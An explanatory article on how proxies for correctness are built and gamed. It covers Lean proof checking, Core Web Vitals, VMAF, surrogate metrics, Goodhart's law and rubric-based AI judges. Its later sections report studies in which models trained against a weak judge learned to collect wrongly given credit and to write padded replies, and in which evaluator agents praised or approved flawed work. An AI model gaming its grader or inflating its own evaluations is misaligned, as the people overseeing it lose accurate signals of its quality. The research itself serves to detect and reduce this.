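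The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem could be checked more completely, because a trusted version already existed. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalised the theorem's proof in eleven days. Anthropic reports that the only Lean people wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the goal. Afterwards a comparison program confirmed that the proved statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which human experts maintain. Lean's Comparator tool does this kind of check. A user gives it a file with the trusted statement, a file with the solution, the names of the theorems and a list of permitted axioms. The list prevents a dishonest author from assuming the conclusion as an axiom. Comparator can also run the proof through a second kernel, which helps guard against bugs in the first. Lean has had such bugs, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat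 by hand says Claude did it* describes how the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked for signs that the agents had exploited one. He had an AI agent search the 13-million-line project for every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and it found about 100.

Comparison is harder where no trusted statement exists. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the relevant ones. Xena thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against a mistake that would make the theorem false, such as leaving a group off the list, but it can't rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

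Still, reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. When Succinct used Claude to formalise a cryptographic protocol, most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* estimates that a full protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct's engineers had Claude put each formal statement beside a plain English version to help with this audit, which they found significantly easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

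## How do engineers turn a felt quality into a number?

Tests and proofs need an exact description of correct behaviour, which nobody has for "this web page feels fast" or "this film looks good on my television". For such qualities, engineers build a proxy metric that tends to rise and fall with people's judgements.

Suppose drivers complain that some of the route planner's shortest routes are hard to follow. The developers first have to decide what "easy to follow" means, perhaps that a stranger to the county could drive the route without getting lost. Then they look for signs of it that a computer can count, such as turns and junctions without signposts. They ask fifty drivers to rate 200 routes from 0 to 10, and fit a formula to the ratings. It might come out as

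ease = 9 − 0.2 × turns − 0.8 × unsigned junctions

so a route with ten turns and two unsigned junctions scores 5.4. Next they choose a threshold, say 5, below which the planner offers a longer but simpler route. Every year or so they ask new drivers to rate new routes, because the formula may have captured quirks of the first fifty drivers, and because turns may matter less once most cars read directions aloud.

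Most proxy metrics come from some version of these steps. In the two cases below, Google's engineers chose their formulas by hand and checked them by looking at web pages, while Netflix's engineers fitted theirs to viewers' ratings.

### Core Web Vitals

Google's Core Web Vitals are three measurements of how a web page feels to use. web.dev's *How the Core Web Vitals metrics thresholds were defined* (2020), which Google updated in 2025, gives the current thresholds:

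| Metric | What it measures | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Contentful Paint (LCP) | Time until the main content has probably appeared | 2.5 seconds or less | Over 4 seconds |
| Interaction to Next Paint (INP) | Time from a click, tap or key press to a visible response | 200 milliseconds or less | Over 500 milliseconds |
| Cumulative Layout Shift (CLS) | How far visible content jumps around unexpectedly | 0.1 or less | Over 0.25 |

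Google judges a site by the 75th percentile of readings from real visits, so a site is good on LCP if at least 75% of visits took 2.5 seconds or less. A higher percentile would cover more visitors but be noisier. With 100 visits, five on bad connections are enough to change the 95th percentile, while it takes 25 to change the 75th.

In Conffab's *Overview of the Core Web Vitals metrics*, a recorded talk, Annie Sullivan of Google's Chrome team explains how the team arrived at Largest Contentful Paint (LCP). The team wanted to measure when a page's main content becomes visible. An existing metric recorded when the first text or image appeared, but that was much too early. Another, Speed Index, matched the main content well, but tools usually calculate it from a video of the page loading, and a browser couldn't do that on every visit without slowing the page down. A browser can record when it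 draws each image and block of text with little overhead, so the team tried several formulas based on those times, such as the time of the largest image or the last piece of text. They loaded several thousand pages, marked each formula's result on a filmstrip of the page loading, and looked closely at the pages where the formulas disagreed or gave extreme values. The time of the largest image or text block did best.

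The layout metric, CLS, scores each shift by multiplying two fractions. If a late-loading image pushes text down by 25% of the screen's height and the movement affects 40% of the screen, the shift scores 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The first version of CLS added up all the shifts during a visit. This gave very poor scores to pages that people kept open for a long time, such as an endlessly scrolling feed whose footer slips down a little whenever new posts load. Sullivan's team thought these shifts were slightly annoying but didn't become more annoying over time. They changed the formula to group shifts into bursts, which end after a second without movement or after five seconds in total, and to report only the worst burst. The feed now gets a good score of about 0.05.

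Google's thresholds had to reflect both what people notice and what sites can achieve. Research on attention suggested that people start to lose focus after 0.3 to 3 seconds. In April 2020, only 3.5% of sites loaded within one second on phones by the 75th-percentile standard. Even the best sites could not reliably load within two seconds, but they could within 2.5, so Google chose 2.5 seconds as the threshold. Google had no research to use for layout shifts, so the team relied on its own testing, in which shifts of 0.15 or more were consistently disruptive.

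The compromise is most obvious for responsiveness. Studies of virtual buttons found that people rated the button's quality very low when the response took 300 milliseconds, and web.dev acknowledges that this would ideally be the "poor" threshold. But a 300-millisecond limit would have rated 55% of the 10,000 most popular sites "poor" on phones, so Google set the limit at 500. A page that takes 400 milliseconds to respond therefore "needs improvement", though users in those studies would have called it bad. A checker that uses these thresholds judges pages by the standards of the existing web.

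In 2024, Google also replaced one of the three metrics, First Input Delay, with INP. First Input Delay measured only how long the browser took to start handling a visitor's first action. web.dev's *The research and methodology behind Core Web Vitals thresholds*, an earlier version of the same page, lists it with a threshold of 100 milliseconds, which Sullivan said about 75% of sites already met on phones. INP also covers later actions and includes the time until the screen changes.

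Digital Applied (2026) reports that 55.9% of sites passed all three Core Web Vitals in May 2026. In *The History of Core Web Vitals*, Osmani cites a finding that users are 24% less likely to abandon pages that meet the thresholds. That finding supports the metrics, but companies that build fast pages may also make them better in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole difference.

### VMAF

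Netflix compresses each film into many versions for different screens and connection speeds. It needs to know how good each version looks, but people cannot watch them all. For decades engineers used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which they calculate from the average squared difference between the original's pixels and the copy's. The result is in decibels, and a higher number means a closer copy.

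Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) can be a poor match for what people see. In *Toward A Practical Perceptual Video Quality Metric*, Li, Aaron and colleagues (2016) compare two compressed clips, one of a crowd and one of a fox, which both had a PSNR of about 31 decibels. Viewers gave the crowd 82 out of 100 and the fox 27. Errors are harder to spot among hundreds of moving people than on a single animal.

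Netflix's replacement is called Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion (VMAF). Its engineers took 34 six-second clips from the Netflix catalogue, added some public ones, and compressed them at various resolutions and data rates to make about 300 damaged videos. Viewers sat on a couch in a room set up like a living room, watched each original followed by its damaged version, and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (not noticeable). The engineers converted the ratings to a scale on which the original scores 100. They then computed three kinds of measurement for each video:

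- how much of the original's visual information survives in the copy;
- how much visible detail the copy has lost;
- how much the picture changes from one frame to the next.

A machine-learning method called support vector regression learned to combine these to predict the ratings. On clips the engineers had kept out of the training data, VMAF's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with viewers' scores, against 0.725 for PSNR. On LIVE, a public dataset that other researchers had built, VMAF's correlation fell to 0.655, below a rival metric's 0.767. Netflix had deliberately fitted VMAF to its own kind of material, so some drop was to be expected.

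*Evaluating Video Quality Metrics for Neural and Traditional Codecs using 4K/UHD-1 Videos* (Herb, Ramachandra Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent test in which 30 people rated 216 videos. VMAF had a correlation of 0.886 with their ratings, and PSNR had 0.750. But among different compressions of the same clip, PSNR ranked the videos slightly better than VMAF did (0.953 against 0.940). PSNR's weakness is in comparing clips with different content, which an engineer choosing between two compressions of one film doesn't need to do. A proxy's correlation therefore depends on which items are being compared, and a single published figure can overstate or understate how well the proxy will work for a particular use.

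An engineer also needs a threshold to use VMAF as a pass-or-fail check. RealNetworks' *VMAF Reproducibility* tested the metric with its own viewers and suggested a score of about 93. At that score, the vast majority of an audience should see either no difference from the original or one that doesn't annoy them.

The best-known failure of VMAF is that sharpening a picture or raising its contrast can increase the score whether or not the picture looks better. Part of the formula, a factor called *g*, estimates how strongly the copy reproduces the original's local contrast. Compression normally weakens contrast, so *g* is below 1, but sharpening can push it above 1, and the copy can then score higher than the original. *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (Li, 2020) gives scores for one uncompressed frame, without VMAF's usual cap at 100. The original scored 97,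 a sharpened version 112, and a version with its contrast spread out by histogram equalisation 144. Moderate sharpening can please viewers, but the score keeps rising after the sharpening has gone too far. This also makes comparisons between compression programs unfair, since one program can raise its score by sharpening the picture before compressing it.

Netflix responded with a version called VMAF NEG, for "no enhancement gain", which caps *g* at 1. The same two altered frames then scored 85 and 79. Other adjustments could still raise the NEG score. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021) used an automatic search to find picture adjustments that increased VMAF by up to 218.8% and NEG by up to 23.6%. When 114 people viewed some of the videos adjusted to raise VMAF, most adjustments left the picture looking the same or worse.

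VMAF can also give false fails. It measures how closely a copy matches its source, so, as Streaming Media points out, it may give a lower score to a video in which an AI model has repaired flaws in the source.

### Short-term metrics for long-term outcomes

VMAF's engineers needed only an afternoon to get the human verdict they were predicting. Online companies often care about outcomes that take months, such as whether subscribers stay. They evaluate a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one, but they can't wait months for every result. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with over ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most last between three days and three months.

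*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes a streaming service that tests how a new recommendation algorithm affects retention after 90 days. Users join the test over twelve weeks. At a review in month four, the service knows the 90-day result for only about a third of them, but it knows how much everyone watched in their first week. If it decides based on first-week viewing, it is using a surrogate, a short-term metric in place of the long-term outcome.

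The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 when this is safe, for medical trials that use measures such as blood counts in place of survival. Let T be the version a user saw, S the surrogate and Y the long-term outcome. The central condition is

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

In words, once we know how much someone watched in the first week, knowing which algorithm they had tells us nothing more about whether they will stay. The condition fails if the change affects the outcome by any route that bypasses the surrogate. Clickbait, for example, gets people to click now but also makes them trust the site less, and clicks don't measure that loss of trust. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) warns that teams can't test this kind of condition in practice, because the test would need the long-term data they are trying to do without.

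Teams can look back at experiments that ran long enough to show both early and long-term results. According to *PROXIMA* (2026), Netflix did this with 1,098 versions from 200 A/B tests. Conclusions drawn from the first 14 days agreed with the 63-day outcomes 95% of the time. Precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about one in five launches based on the early data would have lacked support from the later data. The agreement rate can be higher than the precision because it also counts comparisons where neither the early nor the late result shows a clear effect. Precision is the more useful figure for a team that wants to know how often it will launch a bad change.

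Sigerson and colleagues' experts mostly agreed that short-term and long-term effects go in the same direction, and that it is often hard to find a better surrogate than the short-term version of the outcome. The known exceptions include changes to the quality of content. Facebook removed some penalties for low-quality posts for a random group of users, and the penalties on clickbait and on pages full of adverts mattered most. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube did the reverse and ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. A company relying on three-week tests would probably have made the wrong decision both times.

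Learning a surrogate from ordinary usage records is riskier than learning it from past experiments. People with a lot of free time watch more this week and are also more likely to be subscribers next year, but that doesn't mean getting a busy person to watch more will make them stay. When the music service Pandora ran a 21-month experiment on the number of adverts and compared the true effects with estimates from several methods that used only usage records, the estimates were often wrong and sometimes had the wrong sign. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses a company's log of earlier A/B tests to pick the proxy that would have guided past decisions best. Few platforms have enough long experiments to do this well, though, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

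### Goodhart's law

Old experiments show how well a proxy performed on the changes people happened to try. It may perform worse once people start choosing changes because they score well on it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a pattern in past data usually breaks down once people rely on it to control what happens. People usually shorten this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to the warning that a good measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

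The simplest form of the law needs no cheating. Suppose a team has *n* designs for a web page and picks the one with the highest proxy score. Let P be a design's score and Q its true quality, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If P and Q are jointly normal with correlation *r*, then

Q = *r*P + √(1 − *r*²) Z

where Z is everything about the quality that the proxy misses. Z also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it is independent of P. Choosing the design with the highest P therefore does nothing to Z, whose average stays at 0, and the expected quality of the chosen design is

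E[Q of the winner] = *r* × E[highest P among *n*]

For *n* = 100, the highest score is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The true gain is 0.7 × 2.51 ≈ 1.76 at *r* = 0.7, and about 0.75 at *r* = 0.3. The team sees a score of 2.51, so the smaller true gain will disappoint them.

| Designs tried | Expected top score | True gain at *r* = 0.7 | True gain at *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
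| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.70 | 1.16 |

In this model a mediocre proxy is still worth using, because the true gain keeps growing, though slowly, as the team tries more designs. Trying 10,000 designs with the weaker proxy yields about the same true gain as trying a dozen with the stronger one, so improving the proxy is often a better use of money than producing more designs.

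### Why rare, large errors are worse

The calculation assumes that the proxy's errors are normal, which makes very large ones almost impossible. Suppose instead that the score equals the true quality exactly for 99% of designs, but a random 1% trigger a bug in the measuring software that adds 10 to their score. The correlation between score and quality across all designs is still about 0.71. But among 100 designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the bug, and a design with an inflated score then comes top. If only one triggers it, the winner's expected quality is no better than that of a design picked at random. On average, the true gain is about 1.1, compared with 1.8 for normal errors at the same correlation.

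The problem gets worse if the errors caused by bugs are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Say the chance of an error bigger than *x* is 1/*x*³, for *x* of at least 1, and a design scores 20. The chance of an error that large is 1 in 8,000. If true quality is normally distributed, the chance of a design being 20 standard deviations above average is less than 1 in 10⁸⁸. The high score is therefore almost certainly due to error, and it provides almost no evidence about the design's quality. As the team tries more designs, it finds bigger errors, and the expected quality of the winner falls back towards the average.

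*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the general case. With normal errors, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. With power-law errors like those above, the correlation can become negative, and further selection then does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the outcome depends on how the errors relate to the goal. In one of its examples, large errors are more likely where true quality is low, so the candidate with the highest score is the worst one. This might happen with web pages if the designs that confuse the measuring software also confuse visitors.

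Teams rarely know how heavy the tail is, because ordinary data contain too few extreme cases. Optimizing for a metric can find such cases, as an image-compression experiment shows. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) took neural networks that compress and decompress pictures and trained them further to raise their VMAF NEG score. For one network, training the decompression half raised the score from 79.8 to 85.1. Meanwhile, PSNR dropped from 31.6 to 13.9 decibels, roughly a sixtyfold increase in squared pixel error, and horizontal lines covered the pictures. Herb and colleagues found that VMAF NEG agrees well with viewers on ordinary compressed video, but ordinary compression never produces pictures like these, so their finding did not show that the score would be reliable here. Language models in training can exploit a checker's errors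 in a similar way.

### Keeping a proxy useful

One remedy is to pair the metric with others that have different weaknesses. Fingscheidt and colleagues repeated the training with a mixed target, in which VMAF NEG had 80% of the weight and two older picture measures had 10% each. The score still rose, to 81.8, but PSNR stayed at 31.1 decibels. Covering a picture with lines barely affects its VMAF NEG score but ruins its pixel accuracy, so doing this no longer improved the overall target. Google paired its metrics for a similar reason. A loading metric alone would reward a site for showing content quickly even if the page then froze when the visitor tried to use it. According to Sullivan, this often happens on sites that go to extremes to show content quickly, because they push all their scripts to the end.

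In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one metric can make up for a loss on another. Teams can prevent this by setting limits on side effects. A streaming service might launch whichever algorithm increases viewing most, provided that cancellations and complaints don't rise by more than a fixed amount. Limits only work for harms that somebody thought to measure, and detecting slow harms such as Facebook's also requires a long enough experiment. An average can also hide harm, so *PROXIMA* looks for groups of users for whom a proxy fails even though it works overall.

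Engineers also need to compare the proxy with human judgement regularly, because both the products and the ways of gaming the metric change. In June 2026 Netflix released a rebuilt VMAF. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *VMAF v1* that the old version tended to score a high-resolution picture with ugly compression blocks above a softer one without them, partly because one of its components measured lost detail and was less sensitive to added flaws. The new version also measures added flaws. The old model assumed a viewer sitting about three screen heights from a television, and Netflix needed a separate formula to convert its scores for phones.

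Reviewing the highest-scoring designs is a much better way to find errors like the web-page team's scoring bug than reviewing designs at random. A random sample of 20 designs has only an 18% chance of including one with the bug, while the top-scoring design out of 100 has it 63% of the time. Reviewing the top scorers also limits the damage. The team can use the proxy to cut 100 designs to five and let people choose among those. If one of the five is there because of a bug, people can see that it is no good just by looking at it.

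## Can written criteria and an AI judge replace expert opinion?

Netflix could fit one formula to viewers' ratings because every compressed video has an original to compare it with. Medical advice, essays and web designs have no such original, and what makes one answer good may not matter for the next. Teachers have the same problem with essays, and many mark them with a rubric, a list of written criteria for a particular assignment. AI developers now use rubrics too, with a language model, called a model judge, as the marker.

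Suppose a parent asks an AI model what to do about a toddler's fever. It takes a paediatrician to judge the reply, but a paediatrician can split the judgement in advance into narrower questions and give each a weight:

- Does the reply list the symptoms that need urgent care? (+5)
- Does it explain how to keep the child comfortable? (+3)
- Does it bury the advice in material the parent didn't ask for? (−2)

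If the rubric also names the symptoms, someone without medical training can answer all three. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine such answers into a reward between 0 and 1. Let *w* be a criterion's weight, and let *g* be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Then

R = [Σ *w* × *g* (over positive weights) + Σ |*w*| × (1 − *g*) (over negative weights)] / Σ |*w*|

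A reply's score is the combined weight of the wanted features it has and the faults it avoids, divided by the total weight. A short reply that only lists the symptoms scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A rambling one that covers both topics scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. If the paediatrician prefers the short reply, the weights are wrong. Changing the fault's weight from −2 to −4 reverses the order, with 9/12 = 0.75 for the short reply and 8/12 ≈ 0.67 for the rambling one. In general, committing a fault raises the score whenever it helps the reply meet a criterion with a larger weight. The original weights also give a blank reply 0.2, because it avoids the fault.

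*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric like this atomic, because each item needs only a yes or a no. An analytic rubric asks for a mark on each of several qualities, such as accuracy and tone, and a holistic one asks for a single overall mark. With an atomic rubric, anyone can see which items a reply failed, but the score doesn't reflect qualities the list leaves out.

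### Writing and applying the criteria

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. But training can require rubrics for tens of thousands of questions, so developers usually have a model write them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model each question and a reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses people's preferences between answers to train a rubric writer and a judge together.

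The judge receives the question, the reply and the numbered criteria. In Mahmoud and colleagues' version, it writes a short explanation for each criterion and then answers true or false. It may answer "true" to a criterion with several parts only if the reply meets all of them. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) also gives the judge source material that the model in training doesn't see. A program can then add up the weights of the criteria the reply meets, or the judge can read all the criteria and choose an overall score itself. Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judge chose the score, but a sum makes it easier to see why a reply got its score.

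### Anthropic's design evaluator

Web design is a harder case than medical advice, because competent designers disagree about what looks good. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a system in which one Claude agent builds a web page and another evaluates it. The engineer replaced the question of whether a page is beautiful with four criteria:

- design quality: whether colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood;
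- originality: whether the page shows deliberate choices or only templates and defaults;
- craft: whether the spacing, contrast and hierarchy of the text are sound;
- functionality: whether users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so the engineer gave more weight to the other two.

The evaluator opened the live page in a browser, clicked through it, took screenshots, scored each criterion and wrote a critique. The builder then refined the page or started again in a different style. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours, partly because using a page takes longer than looking at a screenshot. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) shows why the extra time can be worthwhile. Its judge read the code and screenshots of pages from 671 web-development tasks, and a rubric brought its scores closer to human ratings.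 But a judge can't reliably tell from the code how a page will behave when it runs, such as whether a form will reject a bad entry.

Agents that evaluated their own work tended to praise it even when it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also lenient at first, but the engineer found it much easier to correct. The engineer calibrated it with example designs and detailed scores, which brought its judgements closer to the engineer's own taste and reduced drift between rounds. When the engineer extended the method to whole applications, the evaluator would find real problems, but then judge them not serious and approve the work. The engineer checked its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable.

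The scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off. Later pages were generally better, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last, so it makes sense to keep every version and let a person choose. A phrase about "museum quality" in the criteria made the designs look more alike. The builder could also read the criteria, and its first drafts were noticeably better than pages built without them, even before any feedback. Some of the improvement therefore came from the written criteria alone. One engineer wrote the criteria, calibrated the evaluator and assessed the results, so the experiment suggests that a rubric can convey one person's taste, but it doesn't show that other designers would agree with the scores.

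### Training on rubric scores

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. The model wrote 16 replies to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. For comparison, they trained other copies on an overall mark from 1 to 10 that a judge gave without a rubric. The rubric-trained model did up to 31% better on HealthBench, in relative terms, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", worked less well than criteria written for each question.

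A smaller experiment, which used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question and reply | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
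| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. Model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, but only when the model had a good answer to work from. Expert knowledge still mattered, although it could come from an existing answer.

The HealthBench result has a weakness because GPT-4o-mini judged the replies both in training and in the main test. A model that had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes would have scored well in both. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because its questions have an answer key.

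By 2026, developers could do without reference answers. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) created rubrics from the prompts alone and used them to train four models. The models' average scores over five benchmarks of writing, instruction-following and general requests rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. On a creative-writing benchmark, the smaller of their two Qwen3 models rose from 59.4 to 79.8, and the larger from 77.3 to 82.6. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (November 2026) reports a HealthBench score 14.6% above its starting model's, and larger gains than from training on rubrics written for each question.

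### Turning criteria into code

A model judge must read every reply, which is slow and expensive when training produces millions of them. Code is much cheaper to run and gives the same result every time. Weng and colleagues therefore have a model pick out the requirements in each prompt that a program can check exactly, such as a word limit, a number of items, a required phrase or a format, and turn them into code before training begins. The model judge checks the requirements that depend on meaning.

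Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, went further and tried to put the whole judgement into code. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short programs based on ten rubrics. A program for logical coherence, for instance, might measure how many words neighbouring passages share and subtract points for text that breaks off. For each dataset, they kept the programs that did best on a few hundred examples, always fewer than twenty programs, and combined their votes. On five datasets of paired answers, the programs picked the preferred answer 78.1% of the time. GPT-5, the best model judge tested, scored 85.7%, and guessing would give 50%. Writing the programs cost about $7, while having GPT-4 label 20,000 pairs would have cost about $364.

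The programs worked best when they decided the clear cases and passed roughly a third of the pairs to a small model judge. This combination was usually more accurate than the judge alone. The programs also weren't biased by the order of the answers. Swapping two equally good answers never changed their verdicts, while it changed the small model judges' verdicts in 40% to 94% of cases. But shared words are only a proxy for coherence, and the programs were easily swayed by formatting. Adding lists, headings and other formatting to one of two equally good answers changed their verdict in 23% of cases. This fell to 14% after a coding agent removed the bonuses for such features.

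The criteria that are hard to turn into code are mostly about a text's effect on the reader. *Compiling the Subjective* (Chauhan, 2026) reviews a method that trains models using similar programs. The method scored 70.05 on creative-writing benchmarks, against 72.72 for training with a model judge, and ran more than twice as fast. Chauhan points out that the paper introducing the method didn't test whether code can capture "emotional resonance" or empathy. A program can count sympathetic phrases, but training on that count would probably teach a model to add more of them.

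Sometimes the only hard part of grading a reply is finding the answer in it. Suppose a question asks for the time on a photographed clock, and the reply says "ten past three" in the middle of a long paragraph. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model find the time in the reply and a program compare it with the right answer. The model doesn't see the right answer, because it might copy that instead of reading the reply. The researchers tested this method on 1,000 deliberately bad replies. Among those written to fool the judge, 18.0% of criteria were wrongly passed. The rate was 21.2% when the model also made the comparison, and 22.4% when the model could see the answer. All three versions were about 95% accurate on ordinary replies, so testing on those alone would have missed the difference.

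### How closely do judges agree with experts?

Mahmoud and colleagues compared model judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge matches the experts' pass verdicts and how well it matches their fail verdicts. Perfect agreement scores 100, and random guessing scores about 50 at most. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The researchers say the leading models' scores are in the range that experts reach with one another on similar benchmarks.

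Other comparisons had similar results. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of chatbot comparisons, while the raters agreed with each other on 81%. On GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of professional tasks, an automated grader agreed with experts about 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other about 71%. On ordinary answers, a good model judge is therefore roughly as reliable as another expert.

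However, a panel of model judges may be less independent than a panel of experts. Each of the three leading models agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, much more closely than any of them seems to match the experts. The comparison is rough because the measures and the answers were different, but it suggests that the models share some mistakes, which adding a fourth model wouldn't correct.

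### Gaming the judge and gaming the rubric

The models in these comparisons had not been trained to score well with the judge. Such training changes a model's answers, and the main objection to rubric rewards is that the judge's verdicts then become less reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this in May 2026. They trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, some with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and some with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model. The three leading models, which were not used in the training, marked the same replies against the same rubrics.

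With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria the model had just started to get credit for and calculated the share of that credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Models two and four times larger gamed the weak judge in the same way.

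The two judges' agreement with medical experts had differed by only four points. Yet the weak judge gave about seven times as much wrong credit during training as the strong one, because training reinforces whatever a judge wrongly accepts. It also matters whether a judge errs toward passing or failing work. Another candidate judge the researchers tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly passed 37% of medical criteria and wrongly failed only 1%, so a model in training could have collected a lot of reward for work it hadn't done.

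The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. Judges gave credit when a reply met only one part of a criterion with several parts, when it only implied what the criterion required, or when it was merely on the right topic. In the fever example, "see a doctor if you are worried" might get credit for listing the urgent symptoms. The strong judge made fewer of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. Rubric writers can reduce the first kind by giving each requirement its own item.

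The rubrics were still flawed even with a better judge. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it compared the replies without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall quality fell by 1.02 points, and its replies were nearly three times as long.

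The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble, which nobody can do. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. In effect, the model learned to write replies like the rambling one that scored 0.8 in the fever example.

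The comparison without rubrics partly set one list of criteria against another, because its instructions described five qualities, including conciseness, and told the judges to pay special attention to false claims. This could explain some of the preference for shorter replies, but more factual errors are a loss by almost any standard. The study also had only one training run for each combination of judge and subject. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The researchers didn't train with improved rubrics, so it's unknown how much adding penalties would help.

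These results also make HealthBench scores harder to interpret. The medical model trained with the strong judge improved on HealthBench, even though the judges without rubrics rated its replies as worse than before. About three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics rewards replies for including things. Some of the HealthBench gains that *Rubrics as Rewards* and later papers report may therefore come from longer replies that mention more things.

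### Attempts to make rubrics harder to game

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates wrong rewards but acknowledges that rubric-based training depends strongly on the judge. Other researchers have changed how the criteria combine or how the judge uses them.

Because a rubric score is a weighted sum, a concise reply to the parent that gives good advice on comfort but omits the urgent symptoms still scores (0 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. Yu and colleagues label some criteria as essential and give no reward to a reply that fails any of them, so this one would score 0. *PrismaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that produces images, gives no reward to code that fails to run. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), web applications can score above 0.2 only if they pass basic validity checks. On 15 benchmarks of questions about images, Yu and colleagues'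 full method averaged 77.7 to 78.2, depending on the training data, a modest improvement over the 76.4 to 77.4 from training on the final answer alone. Marking criteria as essential also can't catch faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

Weng and colleagues try to catch faults the rubric doesn't list by also asking the judge for an overall mark without showing it the rubric. The rambling reply could get 0.8 on the rubric and 0.4 overall, while the short reply gets 0.7 on both. If the two marks count equally, the short reply wins by 0.7 to 0.6. But Weng and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the overall mark during training. This may weaken the safeguard in the later stages, when Mahmoud and colleagues saw the most gaming of the weak judge.

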